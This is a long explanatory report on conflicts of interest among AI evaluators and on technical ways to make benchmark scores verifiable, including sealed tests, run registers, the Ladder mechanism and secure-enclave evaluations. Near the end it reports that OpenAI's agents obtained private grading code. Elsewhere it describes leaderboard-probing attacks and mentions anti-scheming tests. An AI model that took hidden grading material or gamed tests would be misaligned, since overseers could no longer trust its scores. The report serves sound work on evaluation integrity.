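A look-back period would not have caught the job talks at Anthropic. The checklist would need a question about current negotiations and outstanding offers to catch those. Some evaluators will also change jobs soon after an assessment without having discussed the move beforehand. A waiting period could reduce the temptation to please a future employer. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

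Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is 19 pages long, while the medical editors' policy is about one, and that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers evaluators' working conditions. But the complaint about research seems justified, because a standard modelled on journal policies would have had a look-back period from the start.

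### Relatives, friends and shared offices

Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would expose any of the conflicts in the following hypothetical case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father has invested in the company and pays for the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

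AEF-1's general clause would cover at least the sister's shares and the job offer, since both are plainly "potential conflicts". But it relies on the evaluator's honesty, because a dishonest evaluator could leave them out and say that nobody had asked. Specific questions help because the evaluator would have to lie to hide a conflict, which is riskier and easier to punish than leaving it out.

Friendships are harder to put into a checklist. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts staff from AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from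 assessing Anthropic under the same standard.

That may be too strong, since METR could keep the staff with the closest ties off a particular assessment. But readers can't tell from a general statement about "some METR staff" whether the people assessing Anthropic have friends there. METR could disclose this for each assessment without naming the friends.

### Donors and shared staff

AEF-1 bars a developer from financially controlling its evaluator, but a donor who owns shares in the developer is a separate party. Bak-Coleman objects that such donors don't have to disclose their stakes. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, so a rule would probably have to require large donors to declare their shares in AI companies before they give.

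Many of the Forum's members share donors and staff. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a charitable funder and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind ForecastBench. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce.

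Connections like these are common in small fields, but they make it harder to treat METR and Transluce as fully separate checks on OpenAI. If both reached the same conclusion about the company, some of the agreement could come from shared assumptions. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to make his diagram of the connections and asks readers to report errors.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies by asking how people would feel if oil investors funded the inspectors who check oil companies' safety. The comparison is fair as a point about perception. But whether someone still owns shares matters a great deal, because a person who has sold them no longer profits from a favourable report.

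### Fear of losing access

An embedded evaluator can work only as long as the developer gives it access. Gyges says that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Bak-Coleman likewise argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access might influence an evaluator's current findings.

Transluce, for example, expects to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access, but the two organisations have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next project. Apollo Research has a similar interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its four-month project at OpenAI as building on earlier joint work, which included testing OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. Apollo may now have to assess models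 that OpenAI trained with those methods.

METR's experience is reassuring so far, because a critical review evidently did not end its relationship with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). Three months later, METR's staff began working inside Anthropic, with much more access.

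That is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly known reasons to welcome a critic. It was preparing to go public, and in September it promised stronger outside assessment. A developer under less scrutiny might behave differently, and an evaluator might soften a report without being threatened. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, but a developer could always give another reason for declining to renew an agreement.

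### Would stricter rules leave anyone to do the work?

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, and he wrote his second post about it. METR's general response is its policy of reducing conflicts and disclosing those that remain. A broader defence of the current arrangement is that there are too few experts and too little money to exclude everyone with ties to the industry.

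Experts are in short supply. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting a bill to create independent oversight says that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them. Someone who has trained such a model will know where to look for problems, and excluding all former employees would leave evaluators with much less of this knowledge.

METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of leading AI companies, which should make its staff less tempted to leave. But as a non-profit it can't offer shares, and at a company about to go public, those could be worth far more than the salary.

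The organisations themselves are also short of money. Tech Policy Press calls the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable" and warns that small ones can become dependent on the companies they assess. One proposed alternative is a pooled fund. METR can refuse payment from developers because it receives donations. If evaluators also had to refuse money from every donor with shares in an AI company, some might have to close or start charging the developers, which would probably be worse.

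These are good arguments against banning everyone who has a tie, but they don't justify leaving questions off a conflict-of-interest form. Epoch AI could have told FrontierMath's contributors that an AI company was paying for the work without losing any experts. An evaluator can hire a former OpenAI researcher and say so on the first page of its report. If a staff member has a serious, current conflict, such as negotiating a job with the company being assessed, the evaluator can usually give them other work for a few weeks.

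Better questions will not help much if nobody checks the answers. The Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations for AI assessors set up complaints procedures, investigate alleged violations and remove members when necessary. The Forum's letter likewise says that conditions like its own should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Outsiders now do much of the checking. Bak-Coleman, for example, found the METR and Goodfire cases by reading public documents.

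## How can a score be checked without trusting the scorekeeper?

A scorekeeper can prove that it did not change a test after seeing the results, publish enough for anyone to recompute a score, and test a closed model while hiding most or all of the questions from its developer. All three have been done, though mostly in small benchmarks and trials. No technical method shows that nobody leaked the questions beforehand or that the questions were any good, so outsiders always have to trust the scorekeeper to some extent.

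### Sealing a test

A scorekeeper can make later changes to a test detectable by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the test file, before anyone runs the test. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

Suppose a test has ten true-or-false questions. The scorekeeper publishes a hash of the answer key on Monday, tests the models on Tuesday and publishes the key on Wednesday. Anyone can then hash the key and compare the result with Monday's hash. If the scorekeeper changed the seventh answer on Tuesday night to help a favourite, the two hashes won't match.

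This simple version has a flaw. Ten true-or-false questions have only 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer keys, so a developer could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the scorekeeper adds a long random number, r, and keeps it secret until Wednesday:

commitment = hash(answer key, r)

*IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, describes this construction. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same code to two different contents.

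A commitment does not show who has seen the file. The scorekeeper could have emailed the answers to a developer on Sunday, and Wednesday's check would still succeed. If FrontierMath had been sealed, it would have passed the same check even though OpenAI had most of the answers. A dishonest scorekeeper could also seal several tests and open only the one that suited the developer it favoured. To rule this out, a scorekeeper needs to publish a single commitment in a known place, with a date that others can confirm.

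*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, uses this method for its 1,200 hidden test items. It also published hashes of the grader and the software that sets the questions' wording. Otherwise, a scorekeeper could leave the answers alone and mark them more generously. A secret key generates the hidden items, so if they leak, a new key will produce a new test of the same kind. *Know2Guess* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, went further by hashing the test, prompts, model settings, grader and the program that ran the test before scoring anything.

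Honest corrections to a sealed test also break the seal. Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam for language models in which the organisers would disclose any bug, fix it and rerun every entry. Nobody has tried their exam yet, but that rule would be easy to adopt elsewhere.

Developers can make commitments too. *Certified in Theory* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and then quietly switches to another. A commitment to the audited model would prevent this. But in the certification process the paper describes, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could tune the model to the test first. It would be safer for both sides to commit before either sees anything. If LMArena had run Llama 4 Maverick itself and published a hash of the file, anyone who downloaded the public version could have discovered the mismatch in minutes.

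### Sealing a forecast

The same method can prove that a forecast existed before the outcome was known. The forecaster hashes "70%" together with a random number, publishes the resulting code, and reveals the forecast and the random number after the event. Without the random number, anyone could work out the forecast early by hashing all 101 whole-number percentages and comparing the results with the published code.

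Metaculus could seal its professionals' hidden forecasts by publishing hashes of them at the deadline, and later prove that nobody had altered them. ForecastBench gets much of the same benefit by publishing its entrants' forecasts long before many of the outcomes are known.

The main weakness of sealed forecasts is that a forecaster can leave the bad ones unopened. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of outcomes, so someone who sealed a prediction for every set could open only the correct one. An organiser can prevent this by allowing each entrant one sealed forecast per question and giving unopened forecasts the worst possible score.

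In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) built a similar system for AI judges. The judge commits to a score on a blockchain, a shared ledger with dated entries, before seeing which model wrote the answer. It then reveals the score, and a program checks it against the commitment. They ran the system on Anvil, which programmers normally use to simulate a blockchain on their own computers, so the trial demonstrates the steps but doesn't provide an independent record. The system also can't stop a judge from recognising a model by its style.

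One study gives only weak evidence that AI judges are biased by names. Seven models scored answers to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. In the two main sets of results, three of the 36 pairings of judge and author show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Hiding the names is still sensible, because it takes almost no effort.

### A register of every run

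Even when a test is sealed, a developer can try 27 variants of a model and publish only the best score. A public register of runs would make this visible. The scorekeeper would record each run before it started, with the date, a code name and hashes of the model, test and scoring program, then add the result even if the run failed or the developer withdrew. Readers could then allow for luck in the published score. Unreleased models could keep their code names until launch, so the register wouldn't have to reveal a developer's plans.

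*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs a benchmark inside secure hardware. The hardware signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model, test and code. The record goes into a public log, so nobody can later attach the score to a different model.

A log like this is only as complete as the records people send to it. To expose selective reporting, the hardware would have to withhold each result until the log had accepted the record. Developers could still practise on similar questions in their own laboratories. Cruz and Aji would instead limit attempts by making each entrant freeze one submission before the exam. They acknowledge that teams could still choose the best of many private variants, but those teams would have to choose before seeing the exam.

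### Recomputing a score

If a scorekeeper publishes the models' answers and the scoring program, outsiders can redo the grading. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), for example, comes with the run records, the hidden tests, the reference solutions and a script that reproduces all 1,642 scores. Hidden tests can't be reused as hidden tests once they are published, so full release suits a finished experiment better than an ongoing benchmark.

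Regrading can catch arithmetic mistakes, wrong answer keys and generous marking, but it can't show that the answers came from the named model, because someone could have edited them or used a better model. Outsiders have to run the model again to check that. This is fairly easy with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it.

Cruz and Aji suggest asking a closed model a few questions twice. In their example, the model first converts 3/4 to 75% and later to 0.75%. Such a mismatch may be ordinary randomness, so it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the model was switched. They also suggest reporting scores for closed models separately, as less certain, because no outsider can rule out hidden changes on the developer's servers.

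Arena released its ranking software, Arena-Rank, in December 2025, and in April 2026 it published the full history of its leaderboards, covering almost three years and hundreds of models (Arena, 2026). Researchers can use the software to recalculate scores from any votes they have, but they would need all the votes to check today's leader fully. Anyone who keeps a copy of the history can see if Arena later alters an old ranking.

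### An audit trail for each benchmark

A reproducible score can still come from a bad test, so Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the scorekeeper did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, it would also include a separate score for the cleaner ones.

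That second score is probably the most useful part. OpenAI never said which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had found broken, so nobody else can exclude them and recalculate the models' scores. Publishing the list would have revealed little confidential information, because the tasks were already public.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't give competitors' scores or explain how it had built or checked the test. With an audit trail, a buyer could at least see whether anyone had looked for broken tasks.

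The scorekeeper would normally write the trail itself, so a careless or biased scorekeeper could still produce a reassuring document. But specific claims are easier to challenge than a bare score, especially if the scorekeeper publishes its verdict on each task. The norm is still a proposal, although *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, has accepted Ganhotra's article.

### Secret questions with a public design

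In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret and its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers, the rule for marking an answer correct and the formula that combines the marks. The design covers the skill the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that skill. The proposal is modeled on the SAT, an American college entrance exam whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

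This is a good rule for questions and answers. A hospital could use a medical benchmark's public design to judge whether it covers the right skills, without seeing any questions. But the design doesn't prove that the secret questions follow it. Truong and colleagues attribute much of the credibility of face-recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency, to the agency having no commercial stake. They are more doubtful about Scale AI, which also keeps its questions secret but sells training data to developers. Their examples suggest that who runs the test matters at least as much as its format.

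One economic argument for hiding the scoring formula is that developers who don't know how much coding and mathematics each count towards the score have to improve at both. In one model, the organiser announces two possible sets of weights and picks between them at random. This can work better than any fully disclosed formula if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the organiser does.

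If the scoring formula is secret, a scorekeeper with a favourite could choose the weights after seeing the results and so decide the winner. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while model B scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 80%, B wins by 69 to 64. A commitment would prevent this, because the scorekeeper would seal the weights before the test and reveal them afterwards.

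Truong and colleagues criticise Arena for using a fixed, public formula that developers can optimise for. That seems a minor problem, since developers still have to win more votes to gain points, and publishing the formula lets outsiders check the calculation. Truong and colleagues also say Arena releases all its prompts, answers and votes, which is more than Arena promises in its current policy.

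### What repeated submissions give away

A leaderboard reveals a little about its hidden answers each time it scores an entry. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, an entrant can change one answer and learn the correct one from whether the score rises or falls. By repeating this for each question, the entrant can work out the whole key in 101 submissions, including the first.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a less obvious attack. The entrant submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden questions. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists would raise the score on 4,000 questions from 50% to about 57%, even if the entrant knew nothing about the subject.

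Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The rule uses error rates, so lower is better:

if E < B − η, publish E rounded to the nearest multiple of η; otherwise publish B again

E is the new entry's error rate on the hidden test, B is the best error rate published so far, and η is the smallest improvement that counts. Suppose B is 20% and η is one percentage point. An entry with an error rate of 19.5% gets back the old 20%, while an entry with 18.7% sets a new published rate, rounded to 19%. The published rate can improve only about 1/η times, which limits how much entrants can learn about the hidden test, however often they submit.

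Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best and the true best among the entries so far. With a suitable η, they prove that this holds with high probability:

leaderboard error ≤ C × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

C is a constant. With 4,000 hidden questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 13%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase would raise the gain from the random-answer attack tenfold, from about one point to 11.

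The guarantee is too loose to be much use for small tests. Leaving out the constant, the limit is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 submissions on 4,000 questions, and more than 50 points if there are only 50 questions. The Ladder did much better in simulated attacks, with only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error much below √(log(k)/n) for k submissions on n questions, even if the entrant prepares every submission in advance. This remaining error comes from the same kind of luck that inflates the score of the best of many private variants on Arena.

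The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 real entries from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and applied a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The top ten hardly changed. They had not tried it in a live contest. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and used a separate set of hidden answers for the final ranking. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the method and improved its guaranteed limit on error. Halving that limit takes about 5.7 times as many hidden questions, compared with eight times under the original method.

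The simplest way to run the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. If a developer had ten accounts, the test would need about ten times as many hidden questions, so the scorekeeper has to know who is behind each entry.

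### Why an ordinary test shows the developer the questions

Outsiders normally test a closed model through its API, which lets other programs send it questions. The model runs on its developer's servers, which need the questions in readable form to answer them. Encryption therefore protects the questions in transit but not from the developer. The developer can promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that this still relies on trust and that data can leak by accident.

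Scale AI limits the damage by blocking models from its leaderboards if they may have seen the questions through an API. This works better for a developer's first test than for later ones. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model, but developers rarely share something so valuable. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model just to keep a benchmark secret.

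### Testing inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, even from the company that owns the machine. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret from which the chip derives a signing key. The enclave uses this key to sign a hash of the software it is running, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This check is called attestation. A test then works roughly as follows:

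1. The developer and evaluator agree on the software and start the enclave.
2. Each checks the signed hash to make sure the right software is running.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Both approve the code, the enclave runs the test, and it releases only the agreed results.
5. The enclave shuts down and erases everything.

The hardest part is that both sides may also want to hide some of their code. Hidden code could copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the enclave can confirm that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere.

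Researchers have tried secure hardware on progressively more realistic tests:

| | Trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Google DeepMind pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts for each of three public benchmarks | Unreleased safety prompts |
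| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Real secrets on both sides? | No | No | Yes |

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of double-blind evaluation. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software that coordinated the tests, lists Google among its early funders.

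The pilot still relied heavily on Google. An enclave normally protects users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI was told about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. Half of the paper's 30 authors worked at Google. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations will trust such a system with real secrets, but the system doesn't yet remove the need to trust the developer.

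Cost and speed are becoming less of an obstacle. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 100 times slower. The model had to be compressed to fit, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%. But their pilot used a small model on a single chip, and the largest models would need many chips working together securely.

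These evaluations now take more human time than computing time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the 2024 trial took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the data and running the test took just over one minute of that. The 2026 pilot also needed legal agreements and code reviews. NIST is now working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, would avoid relying on the chip maker, but *IMMACULATE* notes that they need far more computing power.

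Test materials must also be kept secure from the systems being tested, since OpenAI's own agents obtained private grading code in July 2026. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because a model that altered its test software would change the software's hash and halt the run. Attestation would not catch a model that only copied the code, because copying leaves the hash unchanged. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, so it would have to keep checking during the test to detect later changes.

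## Would a different payer or custodian produce more honest scores?

A different payer or custodian would probably produce more honest scores, as long as the change also covers who picks the evaluator and whether anyone repeats the test. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors filed about 80% fewer false reports of compliance once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them and other engineers rechecked some of their work. Studies of bond ratings and drug trials also link funding from the company being assessed to more favourable results. None of this research involved AI, and the main proposals for AI include only parts of the reform that worked in India.

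### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

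Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They left about half of 473 plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
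- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. The plants also became cleaner, because the regulator could now see which ones deserved the heaviest penalties. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, reports that emissions fell by 28%.

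Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the false readings, rather than a few dishonest firms. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much by itself, since an unsupervised auditor could take the extra money without auditing more honestly. A central pool alone would still have let plants choose a lenient auditor.

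The lesson about incentives applies fairly well to AI, since an evaluator that wants a developer's next contract faces much the same temptation. The remedy is harder to copy. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat a dust measurement, but an AI evaluator has to choose the tasks, the prompts and the software around the model, so two honest evaluators may disagree. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas OpenAI named four assessors for its embedded programme, and random assignment among so few would do less to prevent close ties with developers.

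Plant operators in the Gujarat system also knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day. Even an honest auditor's accurate reading would then have understated the plant's usual pollution. AI developers can similarly submit a model tuned for the test, as with Llama 4 Maverick. The engineers' surprise visits suggest a partial remedy. An evaluator can retest the public version later through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer.

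### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging the investors who read its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

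S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, then rose until the difference disappeared. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase saved the typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

S&P became more generous only with bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Which ratings rose is more revealing than how far, because raising every model's score equally would leave a leaderboard's ranking unchanged, while raising only the best customers' scores would change the order, which is most of what readers look at.

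Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's rules out changes that affected all bonds, but S&P may have altered something else about its methods in 1974. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying. The study shows that ratings changed when the payer did, but not which ratings predicted defaults better.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers, concluding that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government sponsorship. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This shows that the ratings contained information, but an agency can rank securities correctly and still overstate the safety of all of them.

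Applied to AI, the older model would charge the businesses that buy AI systems. These businesses have good reason to want accurate scores before they buy, but once they have signed a large contract, they may be less willing to pay for evidence that they chose badly. A public ranking is also hard to charge for, because anyone can read it.

### Drug trials that pass the usual checks

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of company-funded ones would.

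The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, followed them up or reported all their outcomes. Company-funded studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The standard checks for bias therefore did not explain the more favourable results. Some of the slant came from how the studies were written up, because the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies.

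Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Companies may also pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed, which would give their trials better results even without bias.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full trial plan made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public plan and 84% of those without one. But only 45 of the 409 trials went against the sponsor, so this is a weak test of whether publishing the plan matters.

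The drug trials are the closest match from other fields to a developer's launch announcement, because in both the maker of the product also designs the comparison. A checklist such as AEF-1 might miss the resulting slant, as the standard checks did for drugs. The size of the effect is probably different for AI, because a benchmark with fixed questions and automatic grading leaves less room for interpretation than a clinical trial, while an announcement that draws on dozens of benchmarks may leave more.

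### A computing benchmark that rivals police

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is an industry body that sets benchmarks for database systems. A company runs the benchmark on its own system. According to TPC (2024), either an auditor or, for some benchmarks, a board of at least three experts must certify the result before publication. A company that uses an auditor picks one from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays the auditor directly, which is the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

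The TPC tries to compensate by selecting its auditors carefully. A candidate normally passes an exam, apprentices with an existing auditor, interviews and then needs the members' approval. Auditors also consider looking more closely at results far above earlier ones, a sensible rule that AI scorekeepers could easily adopt.

Its other protection is that competitors can check the work. Companies file a report that discloses their code, database design and tuning, and rivals may copy these for their own TPC tests. Members then have a set period in which to object, which was 60 days for an older benchmark according to TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*. A challenge works like this:

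1. The challenger sends a written objection, and the company has seven days to reply.
2. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, a Technical Advisory Board of seven members' representatives decides whether to take the case.
3. The board hears both sides and recommends a ruling.
4. The full membership votes on it.

A result is non-compliant if its violations together change the performance or price-performance figure by more than 2%. In most such cases, the TPC removes the result and the company has to stop using it in advertising. Withdrawing a result early doesn't stop the review. Companies that disagree with an auditor can appeal to the same board and then to the members.

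The TPC charges a low fee to file a result on its main class of benchmarks, $1,250 for members and $2,500 for non-members, but the auditor's fee is extra.

The system has conflicts of its own. Board members may vote on a case that involves their own company. The members can strip an auditor of certification by a simple majority, which gives auditors a reason not to upset several large companies at once. Customers can't file challenges, and the TPC keeps its deliberations confidential. Its rules describe how checking should work but don't show how many false results get through, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

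Even so, the right to challenge would suit AI. Developers have the skill and the motive to find faults in one another's scores, and they now do this mostly in blog posts and footnotes. Under similar rules, a competitor could have filed a formal objection to Meta's experimental Maverick entry, and Meta would have had a week to answer. OpenAI would have had to defend comparing GPT-6 Astra's score, obtained with a modified harness, to a Claude score whose origin was unexplained.

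The TPC's full disclosure would be harder to copy in AI testing. Its tasks are public, but many AI tests depend on secret questions, and developers won't show rivals how their models work. An AI challenge panel would probably need to ask an outsider to rerun the disputed test in private.

### Who would do each job

Many proposals would change who pays for AI evaluation or who is in charge of it. The table compares the TPC with a shared fund, graded audits, and tests run by a government institute.

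| | TPC | Shared fund | Graded audits | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company, from a certified list | The fund | Probably the developer, on standard terms | The government |
| Who pays? | The company | Developers, through the fund | Probably the developer at first | Taxpayers |
| Who holds the questions? | Nobody; the tasks are public | Undecided | The auditor | The institute |
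| Who publishes the results? | TPC | Undecided | The auditor and developer, with redactions if needed | The institute |
| Who hears appeals? | A board of members, then all members | Undecided | The auditor, on factual errors | A separate panel, if the government creates one |

In the last column, the institute does the testing itself, which is the simplest arrangement. An institute could also hold the questions and hire outside evaluators to run them.

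### A shared fund

The pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Leading developers would each pay in about 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million for a company investing $19 billion and $50 million for one investing $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, move them to a different developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. An independent non-profit would run it, with input from industry and civil society.

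A pooled fund would stop a developer from rewarding or punishing its own evaluator, but the industry would still supply most of the money. Although developers compete with one another, they all benefit from cheap and undemanding tests. Contributions would be voluntary, so developers could leave a fund they disliked. The developer that invests the most would also contribute the most, so its departure would do the most damage. The threat of leaving would be weaker if developers committed their contributions several years in advance.

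Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Developers would also help write the criteria for evaluators. This might be the only practical way to start, but an independent board should probably have the final say on the criteria.

In the Gujarat trial, the central pool contained money the researchers had raised, so the trial did not test a pool funded by the plants. When the state extended the reform in 2015, it used software to assign auditors at random and charged plants a fixed fee for the audit. The AI fund would be more like this later version, and an industry-funded pool might not match the trial's 80% improvement.

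The fund's designers left out two parts of the Gujarat package, the random repeat tests and the bonus for accuracy. Repeat tests would be fairly easy to add. If another group reran a random 20% of evaluations, an evaluator that skewed ten of them would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every rerun. A rerun might still miss a bias smaller than the normal variation between runs.

A fund outside government would face less direct political pressure than a public institute, but it could still fall behind the technology. The plan calls for a list of approved methods that changes over time, and an evaluator with a better test might have to wait for it to be approved.

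### Audits with a grade for confidence

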